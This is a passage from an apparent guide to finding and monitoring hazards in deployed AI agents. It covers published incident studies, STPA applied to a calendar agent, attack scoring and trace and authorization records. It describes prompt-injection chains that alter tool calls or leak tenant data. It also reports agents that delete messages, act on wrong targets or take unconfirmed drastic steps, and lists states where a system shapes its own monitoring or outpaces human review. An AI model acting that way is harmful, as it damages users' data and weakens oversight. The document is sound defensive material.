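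In seven advisories, all three of these weaknesses formed a chain. An attacker's text changes the values that the model writes into a tool call, and the software passes them unchecked to a component that can run commands. The chain starts in instructions and context, moves into tools, and then reaches the permissions that belong to settings. Checking the values would break it even when the prompt injection succeeds. An operator who ranked each weakness separately might still put unchecked tool values near the bottom, because only 12 advisories mention improper output handling, but 10 of those 12 also involve prompt injection.

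Developers also report faults unrelated to security. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,268 posts and pieces of code about bugs in agents, including 951 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Among the Stack Overflow bugs, 22.6% were logic errors, 18.8% involved outside libraries and interfaces, 18.1% were configuration errors, and only 5.9% were what the researchers call model bugs.

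The program crashed in 60.6% of the Stack Overflow cases and failed silently, leaving no record, in only 1.6%. These figures are weak evidence of how systems fail in service. Developers can paste the error message from a crash into a question, but they can't ask about a failure they haven't noticed. Islam and colleagues also discarded posts with too little code or too little information about the problem, which probably removed a larger share of the puzzling cases. The share of silent failures was 5.6% in code from GitHub, where the researchers looked for completed fixes as well as reported issues. Many of the crashes must also have happened during development, before the agent had users it could harm.

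### Why the rankings conflict

| Study | How a case gets in | Most common finding | What seldom gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Somebody published the conversation | Model flaws (76%) | Faults in tools and settings |
| Li and colleagues | A public report describes a single event involving generative AI | Malicious use (198 of 499) | Slow harms, and faults that companies find themselves |
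| Hoffmann | Journalists covered an event involving any kind of AI | AI failures (89 of 200) | Integration harm |
| Shifat and colleagues | Somebody published a security notice about a package | Supply chain (44 of 100) | False answers, and one operator's poor settings |
| Islam and colleagues | A developer asked for help or published a fix | Logic bugs (22.6% on Stack Overflow) | Failures that nobody noticed |

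Some of the conflicts are only differences in wording. Le Jeune and colleagues blame the model for 76% of failures, while Islam and colleagues blame it for 5.9%. But Islam and colleagues use "model bug" to mean that a developer asked a model for something it can't do, such as a picture from a chat model. A working model that states a falsehood would not count, so the two percentages measure different things.

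Other rankings conflict because they cover different kinds of system. Hoffmann and Li and colleagues both used the AIID, but Hoffmann's ranking puts AI failures first, while Li and colleagues' puts malicious use first. Hoffmann's sample includes driver assistance and face recognition, which cause harm through mistakes, whereas Li and colleagues counted only generative systems. Hoffmann also splits malicious use into misuse and harmful design, and couldn't tell them apart in 48 cases. Li and colleagues note a similar contrast with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all types of AI, in which most of the harm affected users and was not malicious.

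All five collections lack ordinary outages. Microsoft counted its own service incidents and found that infrastructure was the main cause, but few such incidents would meet the conditions in the table.

Li and colleagues compare groups of incidents that the same people sorted by the same rules, which makes differences between the groups more likely to be real. Hallucination was common among their 219 incidents with text, while malicious use was the most frequent failure for images, video, audio and mixed systems. An operator of a text assistant therefore has good reason to rank false answers above deepfakes, regardless of the overall totals.

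*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compiles 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action that an agent chose caused harm or served an attacker. In 89 of them, researchers had demonstrated an attack on a real product, and 76 of these were prompt injection. Another 72 had caused harm in practice, but only 2 of these were prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker.

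The agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient, in 23 of the 72 harmful cases, more than any other failure. In another 21, it took a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. The most common harm was data loss. One personal assistant had been told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it shortened its context to save space, and it deleted more than 200 messages.

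Language models assigned these labels. When Wang and colleagues had a model label the 72 cases again without seeing the earlier labels, the new labels matched the earlier ones on whether there had been an attacker in 66 cases. Even if all six disagreements concerned cases labeled as having no attacker, 56 such cases would remain, so the contrast with the demonstrations holds. The labels for the exact cause matched in only 55 cases, so the slightly higher count for wrong targets than for unconfirmed actions is weak evidence of a real difference. The collection leaves out incidents caused by a supplier's infrastructure. Where a report gives several causes, the collection records only the one closest to the agent's decision, so it can't show how often a badly written instruction led to a wrong target.

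Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found the same contrast in a separate collection of 487 records, which covers some of the same events. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

| How the case became known | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw or threat that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |
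| An attack or attempted attack in practice | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |

Incident records are not enough to conclude that prompt injection is a minor hazard. Security researchers look for attacks and publish them, whereas nobody discovers an accidental deletion until it does damage. Victims notice a missing database at once but may never notice stolen data. An operator can reasonably rank accidental wrong actions by recorded harm, and prompt injection by what its own agent could do if an attack succeeded.

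### Why a count is not a failure rate

The number of published incidents depends on three quantities:

R = N × f × q

Public records supply R, the number of published failures of a given kind. An operator wants to know f, the share of uses that fail in that way, but can't calculate it from R without also knowing N, the number of uses, and q, the share of those failures that somebody notices and publishes.

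In Wang and colleagues' collection, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, nearly six times as many. Either heavier use of agents or greater interest from journalists could explain the increase. If use grew sixfold, the failure rate hardly changed, and if journalists became more interested, it may even have fallen.

The share of incidents that becomes public also differs between hazards. Suppose an assistant insults 1,000 users and misfiles 1,000 bookings, and one insult in 100 ends up online but only one misfiled booking in 10,000. The public record would show ten insults and probably no misfiled bookings, although both happened equally often.

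A few prolific publishers can also change the results. Among the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24%. The share rose to 31% without the largest source, a single website, and to 40% without the ten largest. Autonomy may make real harm more likely, but the registry's counts can't establish whether it does. In the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of cases with simple assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems, but nearly all the assistant cases were disclosures and demonstrations. Across the whole registry, the shares lay between 34% and 45% once the researchers gave every level of autonomy the same mix of case types.

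Individual records can also be wrong or missing. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they first gathered, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. One headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* drew 979 records about agents from the AIID and AIAAIC and found only 29 duplicates. The two databases differ somewhat in scope, but so small an overlap suggests that many incidents are in neither.

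### Adding the operator's own near misses

Public records are good evidence that a hazard can occur and of how much harm it can cause. An operator has to use its own records to estimate how often the hazard occurs, because it knows how many requests its system handled. Its records also include near misses, which outsiders rarely hear about.

Incident records need a rule for what counts, since people remember dramatic cases best. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) catalogues incidents from four agent systems that a group of climate and earth scientists built and ran. The group accepted an incident only if somebody had recorded it at the time or they could trace it to a particular session, log, code change or published output.

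The operator also has to calculate the failure rate from the requests where the hazard could arise, rather than from all requests. Suppose the repairs assistant handled 60,000 requests in six months, of which 400 mentioned gas or a strange smell, and staff who checked all 400 found four with too low a priority. That is one failure in 100 reports of a possible leak, but only one in 15,000 requests overall. With only four failures, the true rate among leak reports could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%. If the staff had found none, the rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of reports checked.

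This calculation works only if someone checked all 400 reports or a random sample of them. The mistakes that dispatchers happen to notice give only a minimum count. The record should therefore distinguish "checked and found none" from "nobody checked".

The association could then combine the two kinds of evidence as follows. The figures in the third column are invented.

| Hazard | Public records | Own records, six months | Priority |
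|---|---|---|---|
| A possible gas leak gets no emergency response | No close match in the studies above, although missed danger to users is one of the *RealHarm* categories | 4 in 400 reports, all checked | 1 |
| The assistant cancels or changes the wrong tenant's booking | Wrong targets led to 23 of 72 real harms from agents | 9 in 5,000 changes, all checked | 2 |
| Planted text makes the assistant send out tenants' data | 76 of 89 demonstrated attacks were prompt injection, but only 2 of 72 real harms | Nobody checked | 3 for now |
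| The assistant is rude to a tenant | Well represented among published conversations | 30 complaints in 60,000 requests | 4 |

The ranking orders hazards by the worst harm they could realistically cause, and uses frequency only to order hazards of similar severity. Complaints about rudeness are the most common entry, but they rank last because no number of them would be as harmful as an explosion. The wrong booking ranks high because it could cancel an emergency visit.

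The data leak's ranking is provisional because the association has no evidence of its own about leaks. Its staff can start by checking the assistant's permissions. If the assistant reads emails from strangers and can write to any address, the data leak should move up to second place, even though nobody has seen a leak yet.

This table can't include hazards that appear in no public collection and that nobody at the association has yet come across. To find them, the association has to examine how its own system works.

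## Analysing one deployment for its own hazards

The hazards specific to one deployment come from how its parts, users and operator interact, so the operator has to look for them in its own system. It can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst starts with the outcomes people want to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them, whether by a model, an ordinary program or a person. Thomas (2020) says in *STPA Introduction* that the method can help anticipate software faults, human error, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

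STPA comes from fields such as aviation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted it to AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), building on a handful of earlier applications. They applied it to a warning system for sepsis in preterm infants, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None of the three was an agent. The steps needed few changes, mainly a broader definition of loss that covered wasted time, lost privacy and lost creativity as well as injury. The evidence is the researchers' own experience and a trial of their guideline with four graduate students, which supports the claim that the method is usable but not that it finds more hazards than other methods.

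### A calendar agent and a medical appointment

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply a shortened form of STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in an office calendar. The agent can read all events and their details with `list_events`, change an event with `update_event`, and email an address with `send_email`.

In one example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease from twelve to one the next day, at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses the appointment.

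This happens without an attacker, and all three tools work. The user's consent did not prevent it, because the user was asked only about the new time. A second model could check outgoing emails for sensitive content, but Doshi and colleagues point out that somebody would first have to foresee the problem. The checking model might also fail to recognise the title as sensitive, or hold back harmless emails.

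### The four steps of the analysis

The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder considers unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues identify them by asking what each affected person values and then stating the opposite. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another loss is learning of a change too late. Bob, one of those attendees, doesn't use the agent, so an analyst who considered only its users would overlook his loss.

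The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. One is that an outgoing email contains details its recipient should not see, and another is that an attendee has the wrong time for a meeting. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must meet. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) write three constraints for every hazard, covering prevention, detection and recovery. For the calendar agent, no email may contain details its recipient should not see. If one does, the system must detect it and hold the email back. If the email has already gone out, somebody must tell the user and limit the damage.

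The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands or sets limits. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. A table can hold the same information. The operator's row is an assumption, because Doshi and colleagues describe only the agent and the people around the calendar.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
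|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent | Sets the prompt, tools and permissions; switches the agent off | Complaints, error messages |
| User | The agent | Adds events; accepts or refuses a change | A question about the new time |
| Agent | The calendar and what attendees know of it | `update_event`, `send_email` | Results of `list_events` |

The last column shows two gaps. The user doesn't see the email before it goes out, and the operator learns of a disclosure only if somebody complains.

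It isn't always obvious which controller belongs at the top. Rismani and colleagues note that a physician who is allowed to ignore the sepsis warning controls the warning system, but that the system constrains the physician if the hospital makes using it mandatory.

In the third step, the analyst asks of each control action when it would be dangerous. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four types of unsafe control action: a necessary command that nobody gives, a command that is itself unsafe, a command that comes too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or lasts too long. An analyst might fill in the table for the calendar agent like this:

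| Control action | Not given | Wrongly given | Wrongly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves a meeting | Two events still clash, and the user misses one | The meeting was too important to move | The change comes when attendees are already on their way | The agent moves only part of a weekly series |
| The agent emails attendees | They turn up at the old time | The email discloses the medical appointment | The email goes out before the calendar has saved the change | The agent stops after three of eight attendees |
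| The user accepts a change | The clash remains | The user agrees without knowing what the email will contain | The calendar has changed since the agent asked | Not applicable, because acceptance takes only a moment |

The disclosure is one of eleven entries, and most of the others can also happen without an attacker. Duration matters most for actions that continue over time, such as braking. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent and the people overseeing it, and they left the duration column empty for all seven control actions. However, a batch of emails that stops halfway belongs in that column.

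Tables like this become long. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), analyses drafted by language models contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Their software creates an empty field for every combination of controller, action and type, and the model must either describe an unsafe action or justify leaving the field empty. They warn that without such checks, models cite safety standards that don't exist, write constraints too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), and leave no record of which prompt produced which entry. A completed field can still be wrong, so a person has to judge the entries.

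The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, the ways in which an unsafe action or a hazardous state could come about. Carlucci and colleagues use four questions, which an analyst could apply to the hazard that an attendee has the wrong time:

- Could the controller have correct information and still act wrongly? The agent has the full list of attendees but writes only to Bob.
- Could its information be wrong, late or missing? The calendar tool returns only the first five attendees.
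- Could a correct action fail to arrive? The mail server rejects the email, and the agent doesn't try again.
- Could the action arrive without the expected effect? The email reaches an attendee who is on a flight and can't read it in time.

These four scenarios share a hazard but need different remedies. Better instructions might help with the first but would not help with the other three.

### What a checklist or a list of parts leaves out

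An operator working through OWASP's list would consider the disclosure of sensitive information, but would still have to work out for itself that an email explaining why a meeting has moved could reveal such information.

Two older engineering methods focus on failures of a system's parts. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part can fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace it back to failures of individual parts. Carlucci and colleagues chose neither for their study of AI agents, because working parts can still combine into a dangerous state and a gradual loss of control may have no clear trigger.

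Each of the calendar's three tools would pass any test on its own. An analyst could record the disclosure as a failure of the model, but only if somebody had already decided that an email must not give private reasons for a change. That rule isn't obvious, since in many offices giving a reason would be polite. STPA prompts the decision because the analyst starts from what the user could lose.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, observes that breaking a system down by function also doesn't help to identify functions that are needed but missing, or functions that are unsafe as designed. For example, the calendar agent cannot withdraw an email. An analyst who asked only how each existing tool might fail would miss this, but would notice it when checking how the agent could meet the constraint about limiting the damage.

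These arguments rest on how the methods work, and none of these studies gave one system to several teams with different methods and compared the hazards they found. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The written steps at least let a colleague see where two analyses differ.

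### Turning two requirements into two rules

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the losses. They translate each one into a rule that software can check, because nobody can guarantee that a model will follow a requirement written in ordinary language.

| Subject | Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Notification emails contain only essential details (time, place, title, description). They contain no private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorises it. | All details of an event are private to people who do not attend it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data private to its recipient. |
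| Order of tool calls | Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees. | One `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event`. |

Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so the data-flow rule forbids sending him its title. Software can apply this rule by checking the list of attendees, without classifying the title as medical.

Derived information is harder to handle. Everything the tools return goes into the same context and can influence whatever the model writes next. The agent suggested three o'clock because of the appointment, so on a strict reading of the rule, it could not tell Bob even the new time. The rule lets users confirm what counts as private, and the user's agreement to the new time could serve as permission to share it.

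As worded, the rule on order applies even when a call to `update_event` fails. If the calendar rejects the change, the agent must still email all attendees, who may then turn up at a time that isn't in the calendar. A safer version would require the emails only after a successful update.

### Forbid, require, allow or ask

Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of enforcement:

| Kind | Effect | Example |
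|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Software blocks the action automatically | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | The action must happen | Every attendee receives an email after an update |
| Allow | The action goes ahead without a question to the user | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
| Ask | The user must confirm | An email would include private information |

The choice determines how independently the agent can act. A cautious operator could forbid all emails once the agent has called `list_events`, so that it cannot pass on what it read. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so this ban would block the notifications that the rule on order requires. Removing unrelated events from the context before the model writes the email would avoid the conflict. A template with fields for the meeting's title, old time and new time would also avoid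 it, although the model could still fill in the wrong title.

If a system asks people about everything, they get too many questions and stop reading them. Doshi and colleagues would have it ask only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. For example, an operator might require confirmation for emails to outside recipients but not for internal ones.

Software outside the agent has to check every tool call against the rules before the call takes effect, as a later section explains. To do so, it needs information about the tools and their data. The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools that the GitHub agent also used, currently has only a few optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues would make at least three labels compulsory:

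- capabilities, such as whether a tool can only read, can also write, or can execute programs;
- confidentiality, meaning whether the data is sensitive;
- trust level, meaning whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted.

With these labels, software can block data marked "private" from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. If a label is "unsure", the software asks the user. Both checks depend on correct labels. An operator can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but for tools from an open market, Doshi and colleagues suggest accepting only trusted vendors or requiring certification.

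The evidence for the approach comes from a formal model, not a running deployment. Doshi and colleagues described the tools, messages, labels and rules in Alloy, a language for specifying systems in logic. Alloy's analyser then searched every sequence of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

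That result covers only sequences within the limit and assumes that the real tools behave as the model describes. It can't show how often a calendar would mislabel an event or how many questions users would tolerate. When the paper appeared, building the software to enforce the rules and testing its effect on users were still future work.

### Hazards in the organisation around an agent

The two calendar rules cover the agent's actions but not the operator's. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a wider system, a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent internally. They reconstructed it from public documents and included three controllers: the engineer, the agent, and a safety and security team. They identified eight hazardous states. The second column gives invented examples of the same states for the calendar agent.

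| Hazardous state | What it could mean for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| The system's permissions exceed its task | It can edit the calendar of everyone in the company |
| People put its output to use without effective independent checks | Emails go out with no check outside the model |
| Only automatic filters decide what monitoring data reaches people | A model sorts complaints and discards the one about the appointment |
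| Safeguards do not match the system's abilities or independence | One confirmation, designed for a single meeting, now covers a whole week |
| The task exceeds what the operator has validated | Tests covered only internal meetings, but the agent now negotiates with clients |
| The system acts faster than people can detect and intervene | An email arrives within seconds, and a reviewer reads the log the next morning |
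| The system influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Its own past emails become the examples of acceptable ones |
| Technical dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or return to an earlier version | Switching it off leaves half the attendees with the old time |

Most of these states would not appear in a test of the model. In the coding case, the safety team can stop a running agent. This is normally safe, but it is useless if it comes too late. Where public documents give a figure, the delay between the end of an interaction and human review is about 30 minutes. The delay can grow if the signal waits in a queue or several people have to approve the stop, so the team can fail to prevent the harm even when everyone follows the procedure correctly.

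Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company, and they present the eight states as candidates to check. A language model suggested about 250 loss scenarios, and another instance of the model grouped them into general patterns. Using the model this way may have affected what the researchers considered. Operators can best use the list as a set of questions about their own control structures.

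### When a risk score suits better

STPA doesn't rank the hazards and constraints it identifies. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left theirs unranked because estimating severity and likelihood requires operating data that companies don't publish. An operator can make these estimates from its own records, but those records are little help with attacks that nobody has tried yet.

For attacks, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, propose a scoring method and apply it to a modelled healthcare assistant. They consider three goals an attacker might have: interfering with treatment, leaking health records, and making records unavailable. For each goal they draw an attack-defence tree, which branches into the steps that would achieve the goal and the defences against each step. Every step receives an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System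 (CVSS), a widely used scale in computer security:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The factors represent how close the attacker must get (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a legitimate user must act (UI). Conditions that make an attack easier have higher values. A simple network attack that needs neither an account nor a user's help scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the values from published vulnerabilities that resemble each step, which requires some judgement. The score comes from the easiest step if the attacker can choose between steps, and from the hardest if the attacker needs several.

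For prompt injection, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, for example by infecting a user's computer, and then deliver the harmful text. Both stages score 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for the impact on treatment and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10. The researchers then recalculate exploitability with different defences:

| Defence | Exploitability of the path |
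|---|---|
| None | 3.89 |
| Guardrails against harmful prompts only | 2.22 |
| Protection of every way into the prompt channel | 1.62 |
| Both, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 |

Human approval is in the highest of four cost levels but doesn't lower the score further, because protecting the prompt channel already makes the first stage just as hard. An operator with a limited budget can use this result to avoid paying for two controls that achieve the same reduction. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see value in human approval as a last resort, which the score doesn't reflect.

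The method has other limitations. Logging and alerts can shorten an incident, but they don't change the score because they don't make an individual attack harder. Many paths also score about 7.5, so Nagaraja and Bahsi use the scores mainly to rank and compare defences. They warn that paths with the same score can have different weaknesses and need different remedies. Most importantly for the calendar agent, a disclosure without an attacker gets no score because there is no attack path.

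Scoring suits an operator that knows the likely attack paths and has to choose between defences. It also helps a security team that uses CVSS for its other software. STPA is the better starting point when the operator doesn't yet know its hazards, or when accidents matter as much as attacks. An operator can combine the two methods by scoring only the STPA scenarios that involve an attacker.

### A hazard register for the calendar agent

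A hazard register is the operator's current list of hazards, with the cause, the constraint and the person responsible for each. Each hazard needs a responsible person because rules become outdated. Carlucci and colleagues examined public documents from AI developers and found detailed descriptions of access controls and restricted environments, but the documents named nobody responsible for the policies behind them. The register below has one invented entry for each of the five levels.

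| Level | Hazard and loss | Mechanism | Constraint and enforcement | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An email contains details private to its recipient (privacy) | The model gives a medical appointment as the reason for a change | Forbid data from an event in emails to people who do not attend it | Developer of the agent |
| Instructions and context | The calendar shows a fixed meeting at a new time (missed meeting) | The system prompt does not state which meetings must stay where they are | Ask the user before moving a meeting marked as fixed | Author of the prompt |
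| Tools and integrations | Attendees have a time that differs from the calendar (missed meeting) | `update_event` reports success before the calendar has saved the change | Require `update_event` to return the saved time, and require emails only if it matches | Engineer responsible for the calendar connection |
| Settings and infrastructure | The agent can read and change calendars outside its task (privacy, lost events) | It runs under an administrator's account | Forbid access to any calendar except the user's own | IT administrator |
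| People and organisation | Users approve emails they have not read (privacy) | The agent asks so often that users accept out of habit | Allow routine notices; ask only about private data, and show the full text and recipients | Manager of the service |

Each row also needs a signal that would reveal the hazard in operation, which the next section supplies.

A register describes one configuration, so it must be reopened when the deployment gets a new tool, prompt, permission or model. A new tool can give the agent a route that the rules don't cover. For example, a ban on `send_email` alone doesn't stop the agent from posting to a chat channel. A new prompt, such as an instruction to explain every change politely, can work against a constraint. A new permission, such as access to a manager's calendar, can expose the agent to events whose titles reveal a planned dismissal. Carlucci and colleagues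 warn that when the model changes, its behaviour can shift overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model.

A new group of users can invalidate an assumption that nobody wrote down. The data-flow rule lets every attendee see all the details of an event, which is harmless for most staff meetings. But if a clinic uses the agent to schedule group therapy, the list of attendees is itself private. The operator would have to return to the losses, include the patients among the people affected, and work through the steps again, because adding a row to the register would not be enough.

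Some changes are too gradual to trigger a review. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more work without more time. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. The operator therefore also needs a fixed date for reopening the register, even if nobody has identified a change.

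## Deciding what to record and which signal reveals each hazard

A signal can reveal a hazard only if the system records the data behind it. If the calendar agent's operator keeps no copy of outgoing emails, no later check can find one that disclosed a medical appointment. The operator therefore has to decide what to record when it chooses its signals, before anything goes wrong.

### Six kinds of monitoring

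Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds. The last column adds invented examples for the calendar agent.

| Kind | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of clashes that the agent resolves |
| Operations | Does the infrastructure give consistent service? | Time the calendar takes to respond |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often users refuse a proposed change |
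| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Invitations from outsiders that contain instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Logs that the operator should already have deleted |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether staff end up with more meetings |

NIST staff drafted these categories from the first 23 of their 87 papers, with suggestions from three language models, then revised them in response to the three workshops. At the largest workshop, participants sketched their own categories before they saw the official ones. A larger share of the papers than of the workshop comments concerns security, and a smaller share concerns human factors. An operator that plans its monitoring from published research alone may therefore neglect how people use the system.

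Several obstacles that Rao and colleagues describe affect recording directly. Logs are scattered among the model supplier, the calendar provider and the company's mail server. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. Even if the bank pays to log everything, other organisations hold some of the data and don't share it.

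An operator also sees little of what happens inside the components it buys. One workshop participant could not see what outside providers would do with the organisation's data. Staff who use AI services through personal accounts may leave no record with their employer.

Privacy limits what an operator may keep or share. Activity logs can contain personal data that the operator may not share without consent. Removing names isn't always enough, since the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user.

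Finally, there are no agreed measures. Workshop participants said it is often unclear what to monitor, and some mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. An operator can reduce that risk by choosing what to monitor from its hazard register instead of from the data its software already collects. The evidence for these obstacles comes from workshop comments and papers, so it shows what practitioners struggle with but not how often.

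### What a trace should contain

A trace is the linked record of every model call, tool call and result in one run. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for one chain of records that leads from the user's request, through the data the agent retrieved, its reasoning and its tool calls, to any checks, approvals by people and the final action. For the calendar agent, a useful trace might look like this:

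| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Run and agent identity | Run 5812, step 14, calendar agent version 3.2, started by the user at 10:40 |
| Configuration snapshot | Snapshot 41: model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and settings |
| Inputs, with source and trust | The user's message (trusted); twelve calendar events, three of them from outside invitations (untrusted) |
| Tool call and result | `send_email` to Bob, with the full text; the mail server accepted it |
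| Permission relied on | Rule 7, version 2: the agent may notify attendees of a changed meeting |
| Guardrail decisions | Private-data check, version 5: passed |
| Human approval | At 10:41 the user accepted the question "Move the meeting to three o'clock?" |

A configuration snapshot records the exact model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings in use at a given moment. The operator can store each snapshot once and put only its number in the trace. When a failure begins on a Tuesday, engineers can compare Tuesday's snapshot with Monday's. The snapshot should also include the version of any search index, because a rebuilt index caused the eleven-day failure that Paul and Nandy describe.

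The input field should contain what the model received. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this to an agent that investigates database faults, recording the passages that entered its context rather than everything it could have looked up. The source and trust level of each input matter in cases like the GitHub attack, where the harmful text came from a stranger.

The log needs an entry for every guardrail check, even when the check passes. Otherwise an investigator can't tell a check that found nothing from one that never ran. The entry for a human approval needs to include the exact text the person saw. In the calendar case, an entry that said only "approved" would suggest that the user had agreed to the email, when they had been asked only about the new time.

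When one agent gives work to another, the trace also needs to include both agents' identities, the step that made the request, and the authority that came with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample record with these fields. Without them, nobody can tell later which agent was responsible for a deleted file, for example.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for records of what software does. A span records one operation, such as a model call, and a trace links the spans from one run. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields standard names, so monitoring tools from different suppliers can process them the same way.

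These conventions are still unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, whose product exports data in this format.

Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and the model's settings. It also had separate fields for the model the operator requested and the model that responded. A request for "gpt-4" may get a response from "gpt-4-0613", and a change in the second name can reveal an unannounced update.

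OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* made most of the content optional. It recommended recording a tool's name but made the tool's arguments and results opt-in, because they may contain sensitive information. An operator using standard tracing with its default settings would learn that the calendar agent had called `send_email`, but not who received the email or what text it contained. The agent and tool spans in these documents also had no field for the permission relied on or for a human approval, so an operator would have to add its own.

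For systems in service, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then study timings and errors without reading anybody's appointments. However, the software that uploads this content should run for every span, including those the operator's sampling excludes from the traces. An operator that samples traces to protect privacy could therefore still store every message.

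OpenTelemetry field names also change between versions. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). After an upgrade, an alert that searches for the old name would find nothing, and the team might assume that nothing is wrong. OpenTelemetry lowers this risk by asking existing software not to switch versions by default. Operators should still record the version in the configuration snapshot and test their alerts after each upgrade.

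### What the agent did and what it was allowed to do

A complete list of actions doesn't show whether anyone had authorised them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose own log contains three emails, while the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent doesn't control the gateway, so the gateway's log establishes that the agent sent the fourth email, but not that it had permission to.

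The paper states a general lemma that if the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false, a sound rule must return "undecidable". Suppose the calendar agent's trace shows an email to Bob that mentions the medical appointment. The tool call looks the same whether or not the user agreed to tell Bob.

A "user approved" entry is proof of approval only if it is reliable, and agents often record their own approvals. The program that displays the confirmation button should therefore write the approval record, and the mail server should keep its own list of sent messages. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a similar arrangement in which three programs outside the agent record its tool traffic, commands and file changes, and another program scores how well the agent's own account matches those records.

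*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what an independent reviewer must be able to determine from the records:

- whether each access was authorised at the time;
- whether every delegation from one agent to another was valid;
- whether the accesses taken together stayed within policy;
- whether the requester was entitled to the final result.

The condition on combined accesses matters most for the calendar agent. It had permission to read the appointment and to email Bob, so a trace listing the permission for each call would show nothing wrong. A reviewer can find the violation only by applying a rule about how data flows between the two calls, such as the one Doshi and colleagues wrote.

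The trace should include the version of the permission rule as well as its name, so that a reviewer can judge an action without looking up current permissions, which may have changed. If an administrator withdrew the agent's access on Thursday, a reviewer checking current permissions on Friday could wrongly flag a legitimate action from Wednesday.

Signatures can protect these records against later changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that signing only a trace's structure may be enough to detect deleted or reordered entries without exposing the content. A signature can't show that an entry was correct when it was recorded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stronger design, in which each agent in a chain signs its contribution and the record of actions also serves as proof of authority. This design works only if every participant signs,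 and an operator can't always require outside services to do so.
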